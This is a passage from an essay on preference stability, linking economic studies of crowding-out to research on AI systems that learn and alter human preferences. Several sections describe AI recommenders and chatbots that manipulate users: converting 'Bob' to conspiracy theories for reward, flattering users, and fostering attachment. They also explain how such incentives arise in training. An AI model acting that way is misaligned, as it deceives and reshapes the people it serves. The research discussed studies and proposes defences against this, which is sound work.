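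Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez held households' patience and other tastes constant, so their results do not show that tastes drift. But they used an artificial economy to show how a constant taste can seem to drift. In this economy, people work when young, live off their savings when old, and always give consumption in the next period 96 per cent of the weight they give to consumption now. The researchers then estimated this figure using a model with a single household that lives for ever instead of successive generations. As population growth varied between 1 and 5 per cent, the estimate moved between about 104 and 112 per cent. An economist using the wrong model would have mistaken changes in population growth for changes in patience.

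Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, suspected that the price-setting parameters only appeared to change. If economists let only one parameter change at a time, a change in the central bank's policy may look like a change in how firms set prices. Cogley and Argia Sbordone let trend inflation vary instead and found that a model with constant price-setting parameters fitted the data well. Economists who ignore what villagers expect of their neighbours could make the same mistake with altruism.

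### Moving up a level

When a parameter drifts, an economist can look for a rule that describes the drift and treat that rule as fixed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez described each drifting parameter with an equation that had constant coefficients. They doubted that those coefficients were truly structural either, but set the doubt aside to avoid an infinite regress. Becker similarly described changing tastes with a fixed utility function.

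A higher-level rule is useful if economists can estimate it in one place and use it to predict what will happen in another. Suppose an economist finds that any subsidy cuts caring by three-quarters in one village. In a second village, a man gains 1 from each unit of work on the path and cares 1.2, so he contributes 2.2 without payment. If the rule applies there too, a subsidy of 1 will cut his caring to 0.3 and raise his contribution only to 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3. Under separability, it would rise to 3.2. If he contributes about 2.3, her rule holds in both villages, even though caring itself changes.

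If he contributes 2.9 instead, she can say that a subsidy cuts caring by only a quarter in his village. If she makes a similar adjustment in every village she visits, her rule will fit all of them, but she can't use it to predict what will happen in the next one, so calling the rule fixed only describes what has already happened.

The rule may also depend on the policy, since Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that good design can minimise crowding-out or even turn it into crowding-in. The economist could add a further rule, for example that subsidies approved in a vote reduce caring half as much as subsidies the council imposes. This is worth doing if she then tests it in villages she has not yet studied. She can stop adding rules once the predictions are accurate enough for the council's decision.

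### Stable under which changes?

Hurwicz wrote that the concept of structure is "relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". Two economists can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether a parameter is structural if they anticipate different changes.

The philosopher James Woodward based an account of causation on a similar idea. On this account, a causal relationship has to continue to hold under at least some interventions, but it does not have to hold in all circumstances, as a law of nature might. The wider the range of interventions, the more the relationship explains. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is heavy enough to deform it, but the relationship is still real and useful for lighter weights.

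A fine can have the same kind of limit. Suppose the council expects each villager to do five units of work and fines her for every unit she falls short. A fine of 1 per unit gives her the same financial reason to work as a subsidy of 1. Suppose also that any fine, however small, cuts her caring from 2 to 0.5. She contributes 2.3 when the fine is 0.8, 2.5 when it is 1 and 2.7 when it is 1.2. An economist who arrived after the fine began would correctly conclude that each increase of 1 in the fine produces one more unit of work. But if he used that figure to predict what a fine of 1 would do in a village without one, he would expect the villager's contribution to rise from 3 to 4, when it would fall to 2.5.

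Boston's fire department may have had this problem when it ended unlimited paid sick leave in December 2001 and began docking firefighters' pay for sick days beyond 15. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days the following year, up from 6,432. Hardly anyone would have expected this from the earlier records. The limit was not the only cause, however, because the fire commissioner had also cancelled holiday bonuses after sick calls rose at Christmas and New Year. A department that had always had a limit might be able to reduce it from 15 days to 14 without provoking the same anger.

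### Findings that would favour or weaken each view

The view that tastes are fixed gains support when an apparent change in taste turns out to be a change in circumstances. Chuang and Schechter describe a study in which low-income Americans were more impatient for money before payday than after it, but no more impatient for other rewards. They were probably short of cash, and their underlying patience may not have changed. Evidence against the view would be a change in people's choices while their money, skills, information and audience stayed the same, provided that researchers had measured each of these separately. Stigler and Becker also expected tastes to be similar among people, which has less support. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* describes a test by Dasgupta and colleagues in which attitudes to risk were stable over time but differed significantly among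 individuals.

If incentives only change which motives are active, people should respond the same way each time a payment is introduced and withdrawn. The villagers who cared most before the payment should also care most after it ends. If the effect continued after the payment ended, that would be evidence against this view, unless people had drawn a conclusion from the payment that they still believed.

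If an institution creates lasting preferences, its effects should persist after it ends, especially among people who grew up under it. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, turnout fell back soon after compulsory voting ended, which is evidence that the law had not created a lasting preference for voting there.

Researchers can test whether people construct their preferences by asking about the same preference in different ways. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures of risk-taking, and poor reliability explained very little of the disagreement. We would expect this if people had no general attitude to risk and worked out an answer to each question. But the measures also cover different things, since smoking partly reflects addiction and reckless driving requires access to a car. People may instead have a separate, settled attitude for each area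 of life. That would fit *Measuring time and risk preferences*, which found that people's patience and attitudes to risk were stable and matched their financial decisions, but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas.

The strongest evidence against construction would be people giving the same answer to differently worded questions, months apart, about something they had rarely had to decide. The Paraguayans' stable answers about trust are weaker evidence because the questions were the same each time. Chuang and Schechter suggest that the respondents may have had a firm idea of how they should answer, which might not match how they treat their neighbours.

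## How an AI that learns preferences can change them

An AI that learns people's values may deal with the same people for months, whereas an economist who tests a rule in one village after another tries it each time on people she has not influenced. The AI can misread people's values because it sees how they behave only under particular conditions. Its actions can also change those values, in which case even an accurate reading describes values the AI helped to shape.

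### Misreading the villager

Suppose the council asks an AI system to work out what the villager values, but the system's records begin after the subsidy did. They show that she contributes 2.5 units of work for a subsidy of 1. The system knows that she gains 1 from the project for each unit and that her cost is a²/2. If it assumes separability, it solves

2.5 = 1 + 1 + caring

and concludes that her caring is 0.5. When nobody pays her, it is 2.

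The mistake does harm when the system acts on it. The system will predict that she would contribute only 1.5 without the subsidy, and will advise the council to keep paying it. If the crowding-out lasts only as long as the payments, she would have contributed 3 without being paid. A personal assistant with the same estimate might stop telling her when the village is meeting to repair the path.

More records of paid work might not reveal the mistake. If any subsidy, large or small, cuts a villager's caring from 1 to 0.5, she responds to it exactly like someone whose caring has always been 0.5. To tell the two apart, the system needs records of what they do when nobody pays them.

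Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a broader form of this problem. A reward function gives a number for how much a person values each outcome. The usual way to learn these numbers from choices is to assume that people pick better options more often, but not always:

P(A rather than B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)].

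If someone picks a doughnut over an apple 73 per cent of the time, this method scores the doughnut about 1 point higher. The score is the same whether she prefers doughnuts, was hungry that week, or keeps giving in to a temptation she wants to resist. The method would also make a weak chess player seem to be trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore think that such methods learn a person's "cognitive state", a mixture of her preferences, beliefs, moods and biases. They also cite work showing that no method can, in general, learn people's biases from their behaviour.

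### A model in which the person can change

Suppose the system also sets the subsidy. Each month it measures the villager's work, updates its estimate of her caring and chooses the next payment. If the payments permanently reduce her caring to 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 becomes correct. The system will then predict her behaviour well, so someone who checks only its predictions won't notice that it has changed her.

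Researchers usually describe an AI system's decisions with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, and the system takes an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which never changes, scores what happened. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

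Carroll and colleagues let it change in their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP. The model has five parts:

- a set of states, S
- a set of reward parameters, Θ, one for each cognitive state the person might be in
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and each next reward parameter
- a reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each θ in Θ.

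For the villager, s could be the condition of the path, θ could be how much she cares about it, and a could be the subsidy. A single payment can change both s and θ, so one transition function covers both.

A programmer could put θ into the state and go back to an ordinary decision process. The system could then predict how the villager will change, but someone would still have to decide whether to score the result by what she cared about before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. If some policy is optimal according to all of them, it doesn't matter which reward function the system uses.

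They measure influence against what would have happened had the system done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes her reward parameters follow a different course, or changes how likely each possible course is. If the villager would have lost interest in the path anyway as she grew older, that change would not count. Accidental effects do count, so a system can influence someone without representing her values.

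### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. He scores the two actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
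|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob and the conspiracy theorist Bob each apply their own scores to every step, including steps at which Bob would have the other outlook. Over three steps, the original Bob gives 30 to a system that does nothing and −300 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theorist gives −300 to the first system and 300 to the second. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

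Suppose the designers tell the system to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he judges it at each moment, which seems a reasonable way to respect him. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, but each later one scores 100 because by then he is a conspiracy theorist.

| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
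| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

Changing Bob's preferences earns the system 110 fewer points than doing nothing at the first step and 90 more at every step after that, so the system does better by changing them once the horizon exceeds two steps. This result does not depend on misreading Bob, because the system has exact information about both sets of scores.

The result depends on the scores, which Carroll and colleagues chose as ones Bob might plausibly give. If the conspiracy theorist scored each theory at only 5, changing Bob would never raise the total score. But a stronger initial dislike would only delay the gain from changing him. Even if the original Bob scored a conspiracy theory at −1,000, the system would achieve a higher total by changing him if it ran for 13 steps or more. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both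 Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is permanent. A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will change her reward function if its horizon is long enough and her average satisfaction per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

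A short planning horizon would protect Bob, but it doesn't always help. In another example, clickbait gets more clicks today but later lowers users' opinion of the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead will avoid.

The change in Bob is largely in what he thinks is true. The model treats this like a change in values, because θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluations. This helps a designer who wants to know whether a system has an incentive to change people, but it doesn't show what kind of change to expect. Which of the two Bobs a system should serve is a separate question.

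### Early simulations of recommender systems

Researchers first studied this incentive in recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see online. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a system judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. It can make its users more predictable without changing anyone's mind. For example, a news site that recommends inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and those who remain may be easier to predict. Someone who compared the site's readers before and after could mistake this for a change in values, much as migration from East to West Germany may have exaggerated the apparent effect of communism.

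Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to see when a learning method would produce systems that influence what they have to predict, to make it easier. In one test, the system had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess was always zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Systems trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This could produce systems that made bad guesses now to get easier predictions later, although nobody had changed how the guesses were scored.

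The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where this kind of training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving the systems between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own effects on them, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows how training can exploit such drift, but it doesn't show whether real readers' interests change so easily.

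In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues asked how a company could foresee such changes before releasing a system. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. Its predictions were almost as good as if it had known the true rules by which the users changed. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that optimised only for the next choice did so to a lesser extent.

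Carroll and colleagues judged whether a shift was suspicious by comparing users' new preferences with those they would have developed under random recommendations. They then estimated how much users with the latter preferences would have liked the recommender's choices. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than one with a built-in penalty for shifting preferences. The penalised system still kept users engaged. But the users were again simulated, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have.

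### What real feeds change

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured one system's influence directly in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to one of its two feeds for about seven weeks. One feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The other used X's algorithm to choose and order posts, including some from accounts the user did not follow. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

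About 1,200 of them had used the chronological feed before. Those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of questions about policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They also used X more. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not detectably change.

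Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off for seven weeks had no comparable effect. This looks like a preference that outlasts the institution that produced it, but the algorithm's influence had not fully stopped. It had led users to follow more conservative activists, and people kept following the same accounts after switching it off. People had also chosen their original feed themselves, so those who started with the algorithm may have been harder to move in either direction.

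The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but weak evidence that it changes values, because views about a war or a criminal investigation depend heavily on what people believe has happened. The algorithm also led people to give higher priority to issues such as crime and immigration. That could reflect a change in values, but someone who sees many posts about crime may just conclude that there is more of it. The study also does not show that the algorithm moved people to the right because conservatives were easier to engage, as the system does with Bob. The algorithm may have promoted whatever was popular and changed opinions as a side effect.

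Other researchers have tried to use feeds to make people less hostile to their political opponents. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 9,386 people install a browser extension that could rearrange what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election. Some people kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

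On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That change is tiny for an individual, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year. The researchers found no effect on empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news, well-being or support for political violence.

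Warmth towards opponents is closer to a social preference than an opinion about Ukraine is. But it still depends on beliefs, since people may feel warmer after learning that their opponents are less extreme than they thought. One of the five rankings was designed to show people posts that contradicted political stereotypes. If people had come to care more about their opponents, empathy should probably have risen as well. The last survey took place while the extension was still running, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

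These small effects came from changing rankings for individual users. When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, people who post may adapt to it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested part of this feedback in a controlled experiment. Personalised rankings that also rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and led people to consume more extreme content. This is a change in what people read, which may or may not change what they value.

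### Assistants that take the user's side

A chatbot can respond to what someone has just said, so it may be more persuasive than a feed, and it may also flatter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models of the time and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. One test used posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the writer, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

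The researchers then ran two experiments on the effects of this flattery. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

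| Effect of flattery | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People became more convinced that they were right, which is a change in belief. This may be why they were less willing to apologise, since someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has little to apologise for. She doesn't necessarily care less about her friend. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, so it may also have drawn users' attention away from a concern for that person that they still had. Researchers could look for a change in values by asking people how willing they would be to apologise if they turned out to be wrong. This would hold their belief about who was right fixed, much as a table of conditional contributions holds beliefs about others fixed.

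Both experiments compared flattery with a more critical reply, so some of the difference may come from critical replies that persuaded people they were at fault. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the exchange, so the results don't show whether participants later apologised.

Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If a company trains its models on such ratings, it will tend to get more flattery. Such training wrongly treats a high rating as a sign that the advice served the user well, and the advice also changes how the user sees the dispute.

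### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a change in what people want. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

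In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and gradually came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. A company that relied on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much its users would enjoy a warm model later.

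Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, faster among people with warm versions. At the end, those people scored about 6 points higher than the others on wanting AI companionship in the future, adjusting for how much they had wanted it at the start. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on this desire a month later. A month of talking to a warm model had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

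Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people can want something without liking it, as in addiction. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern.

This is better evidence of a changed preference than the studies of feeds or flattery. The researchers randomly assigned the versions, measured the wish for AI companionship before and after, and asked about AI in general as well as the model people had used. Participants' enjoyment faded as their attachment grew, which would not be expected if they had merely discovered that chatbots were good company. But they still found the warm versions slightly more engaging at the end, so they may have learned that AI companionship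 was better than they had expected. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The study ended there, so it can't show whether they kept wanting AI companionship or sought it out.

In the same experiment, chatbots also changed people's beliefs. After a month, people who had used warm versions scored about 5 points higher on questions about whether AI is really conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, though there was no detectable difference after a single conversation. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but someone who comes to think it has feelings may be sadder to say goodbye to it even if she values the same things in a companion as before.

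### Motivation after working with AI

AI may also affect whether people want to do things for themselves. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), about 200 people rated their motivation for creative work with and without AI help. Intrinsic motivation averaged 4.93 without AI and 4.08 with it. Extrinsic motivation, such as a wish for rewards, fell less, from 3.47 to 3.16. Intrinsic motivation may have fallen more because AI takes over much of the process, which people enjoy for its own sake, but still leaves them with a finished piece of work.

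That result alone doesn't show that anyone's beliefs or values changed. A painter may enjoy instructing an image generator less than painting, yet still enjoy painting as much as before. To find out whether what she wants has changed, researchers would have to ask how she feels about painting after using the generator.

Two sets of experiments come closer to this. According to *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), data collected by Wu and colleagues in 2025 support the hypothesis that AI improves people's performance but lowers their intrinsic motivation when they do the next task without it. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI also did worse once they no longer had it. Liu and colleagues thought AI had changed people's sense of how much effort a task should take, so that work without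 it felt harder by comparison and people were more inclined to use it again.

If that is right, people may value the work as much as before but judge how demanding it is by a new standard. The first anchor in the experiments on unpleasant noises had a similar effect on later prices. People may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, as the cookie tasters may have been when their pay stopped. A drop in motivation on the next task fits all of these explanations, and it does not show that anyone's interests have changed for good.

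Some students describe enjoying their work less, apparently just because AI is available. In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), nearly all the beginning programmers thought AI had affected their motivation in some way. Several felt less accomplished when they used it because they had not solved the problem themselves. A student who knows that a chatbot could finish her assignment in seconds may still value solving problems but see less point in solving this one. Interviews can suggest such explanations but can't establish how common they are.

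Surveys of students often report more favourable effects. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65 per cent of humanities and social science students said AI had made them more motivated to learn, and 13 per cent said it had made them less motivated. People are not always good judges of what has changed their motivation, but *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* also cites reviews and experiments in which students who learned with AI were more motivated than those who had conventional teaching.

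These findings are compatible, because a student may be keener to study statistics when a chatbot can explain the difficult parts but less keen to work through a problem alone. Research on payment shows the same gap between how hard people work for a reward and what they choose to do after it ends. None of the AI studies followed people for months after they stopped using AI, so they could not detect a lasting change in what people enjoy.

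An assistant that learns from its users' requests can't make this distinction either. If a student asks for help earlier and earlier in each assignment, the assistant may infer that she prefers not to struggle with problems. But she may once have enjoyed the struggle and find it tedious now only because help is so easy to get. If the assistant then offers answers before she asks, it can no longer see what she would have done without them.

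## Which preferences should an AI serve if it can change them?

Suppose an AI system could read people's preferences perfectly and foresee how each of its actions would change them. It would still need a standard for choosing between those actions. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, partly with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would dislike the life, scoring each step of it at −10. If the assistant then stopped encouraging him, he would give up poetry and his ambition would return.

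Seven of the standards add up scores over time and differ in whose scores they count or how far into the future they count them. The eighth, ParetoUD, compares plans under each set of preferences separately. The table shows what a system would do under each standard for Derek and for Bob, whom it can turn into a conspiracy theorist.

| Standard | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
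| Real-time | Those he has at each step | Converts him, given more than two steps | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those he has now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Initial | Those he had at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
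| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each step, if the system has not altered their course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

### Present and final preferences

A system that serves people's preferences at each moment will convert Bob if it looks more than a step or two ahead. But a system that looks only one step ahead will push Derek into poetry, because it ignores how he will feel afterwards.

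Serving final preferences gives Bob even less protection. The argument for it is that people are often better judges of an experience in retrospect. But once Bob has changed, his original score of −100 no longer counts. Even over a single step, showing him a conspiracy theory is worth 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Chatbot training often resembles this standard, since people rate replies after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think such training may lead a chatbot to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The system would keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop. His ambition would return, and he would approve of years he had disliked at the time.

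Philosophers and economists discussed a similar problem long before they applied it to AI. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if its own arrangements shape those wants. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only his wants matter, he loses nothing by going without, even though he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. The foreword to his book *Sour Grapes* argues that if people's wants adapted completely, anything a government did would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy wants wouldn't help it decide what to do.

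According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" to mean an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considered adaptation more generally. People who have lived with deprivation for years may come to want little more than they have, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are well off. An AI assistant could have the same effect without deceiving anyone. If it helps a lonely user find films but not friends, she may gradually stop hoping for friends and report that she is satisfied.

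Adapting is not always a loss. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what she can still do, and few people would want her to keep longing to run. Some philosophers therefore ask whether a person approves of the adaptation when she reflects on it. The swimmer would pass this test, but so would Bob, who would approve of his conversion, so the test doesn't separate the two cases.

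### The preferences a person started with

A system that always serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please. This protects Bob if the system learned his preferences before he saw any conspiracy theories. If it learned them after he became a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him more, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that serves a client's initial preferences. It may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed at the start, even if he would eventually have questioned them himself.

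*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole populations. Their values can drift, change from one generation to the next, or shift abruptly when conditions change. An AI system aligned to one fixed set of values makes no allowance for these changes.

Even a system that ignores later preferences may change them. If it serves Derek's earlier wish to be a poet, it will make him one and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he becomes.

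The natural-shifts standard uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, so it doesn't tie them to the preferences they had on one date. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system, so it still makes him a poet. The standard also gives no credit for improving on the natural course. If a tutor gives a student a love of mathematics she would never otherwise have had, the system scores her later hours of study as if she had never come to enjoy them.

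### Better-informed preferences

Designers could instead have an AI serve the preferences a person would have if she knew more. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argued for judging people's welfare by these informed preferences instead of their actual ones. This helps when a false belief has changed what someone wants. If Bob would lose interest in conspiracy theories once he knew the facts, an AI that served his informed preferences would not show him any.

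Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a partial solution, because people's values can also change without their becoming better informed. Derek might know exactly how a poet's life would feel, both before and after he takes it up, but care more about his ambition before and more about his happiness afterwards. More facts would not settle which Derek the assistant should serve. If the designers chose the ambitious Derek, serving him would turn him into the one who cares more about happiness.

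Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suggest how someone might weigh her own possible outlooks. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences, and they take into account how they would see things after a change. In a problem that Bernheim and colleagues solve in an appendix, a person with worldview α chooses a new one, α′, to maximise

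(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′)),

where z(α′) is what she would do under the new worldview and λ is the weight she gives to her current one. Suppose the villager could come to see repairing the path as a job. She scores her present life at 6. Life as a paid worker would be worth 9 to her if she saw it that way, but as she sees things now it is worth only 2. If λ is 0.25, she scores the change at 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25 and makes it. If λ is 0.75, she scores it at 3.75 and stays as she is.

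An AI system could weigh the villager's outlooks by her own λ. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew similarly proposed that people facing decisions that may change their values take a weighted average of what their different selves want. But Bernheim and colleagues describe how people choose for themselves, and an AI system may not be entitled to make the same choice on someone's behalf. The system could also change λ. If it made the villager more open to new worldviews, λ would fall, and she might accept a change she would have rejected before.

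### Influence that every version of a person accepts

Constrained real-time reward lets a system satisfy the preferences people have at each moment, but only if those preferences develop as they would have without the system. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues studied, the system can meet this condition only by doing nothing.

Their other proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if the plan scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. Pettigrew suggested a similar test for nudges, the small changes governments make to steer people's choices. He considers a nudge legitimate if people judge it good for them both before and after it happens. If they were asked only afterwards, a nudge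 that manipulated them into approving of it would pass.

ParetoUD protects Bob and Derek, but it can rule out influence that many people would welcome. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, and she would be glad of it once she was energetic. But she doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, so under ParetoUD the trainer must leave her alone.

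The test can also allow questionable influence. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can get him to aim for three units, and so drink two, by making him anxious about dehydration. He then scores his situation at −5, because he is worried and still missing his target. Yet the plan scores at least as high as doing nothing under each of his possible outlooks, so it passes the test.

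A system in constant use may have no neutral option. A social media feed has to show posts in some order. Researchers have compared feeds with chronological order, random recommendations, another recommender system and no platform at all, and the influence they measure depends on the comparison they choose. An assistant that people consult every day influences them by what it leaves out as well as by what it says. Switching it off would itself be a large change for someone who has relied on it for years. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore call preventing influence "an implausible goal" and want designers to govern it instead.

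### Adding preferences to the description of the world

A model can include the person's preferences in its state, which is its description of the world, but someone must still decide which preferences to use when scoring a step that changes them. The obvious choice, the preferences the person has at the start of each step, is the same as the real-time standard.

Carroll and colleagues proved that once designers have chosen a standard, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, if necessary by including the person's whole history in the state. The proof takes the standard as given, so it can't help designers choose one.

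The scores may not contain enough information to settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's problem the same mathematical structure and scores as Bob's, so any formula that uses only those must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want a system to convert Bob. A designer could add more detail, but would first have to know which details make one kind of influence acceptable and the other not.

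### Removing the reason to influence people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to avoid ranking preferences. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective rewards a system only for effects of its actions that do not happen through changes to the delicate part.

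In their illustration, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short route. A robot with an ordinary objective pushes the person into the river and scores 10. With a path-specific objective, the robot plans as if nothing it does will move the person off the path, so it takes the long route and scores 1. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route. Designers could treat Bob's preferences the same way. The system would score every conspiracy theory at −100, as if Bob still had his original outlook, so it would gain nothing by converting him.

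Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' interests still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever they saw.

Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if accidental influence is unlikely to harm them, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They thought political beliefs might meet it, since most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. The later experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the platform's algorithm changed people's opinions and may have done so only as a side effect. Derek is a harder case, because if the assistant assumes that his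 ambition will last whatever it does, it will make him a poet and make him unhappy as a side effect.

The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers need to know what causes what and to observe beliefs and preferences that people may not reveal. They must also decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues recognise as a complicated ethical decision.

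### Judging how a change comes about

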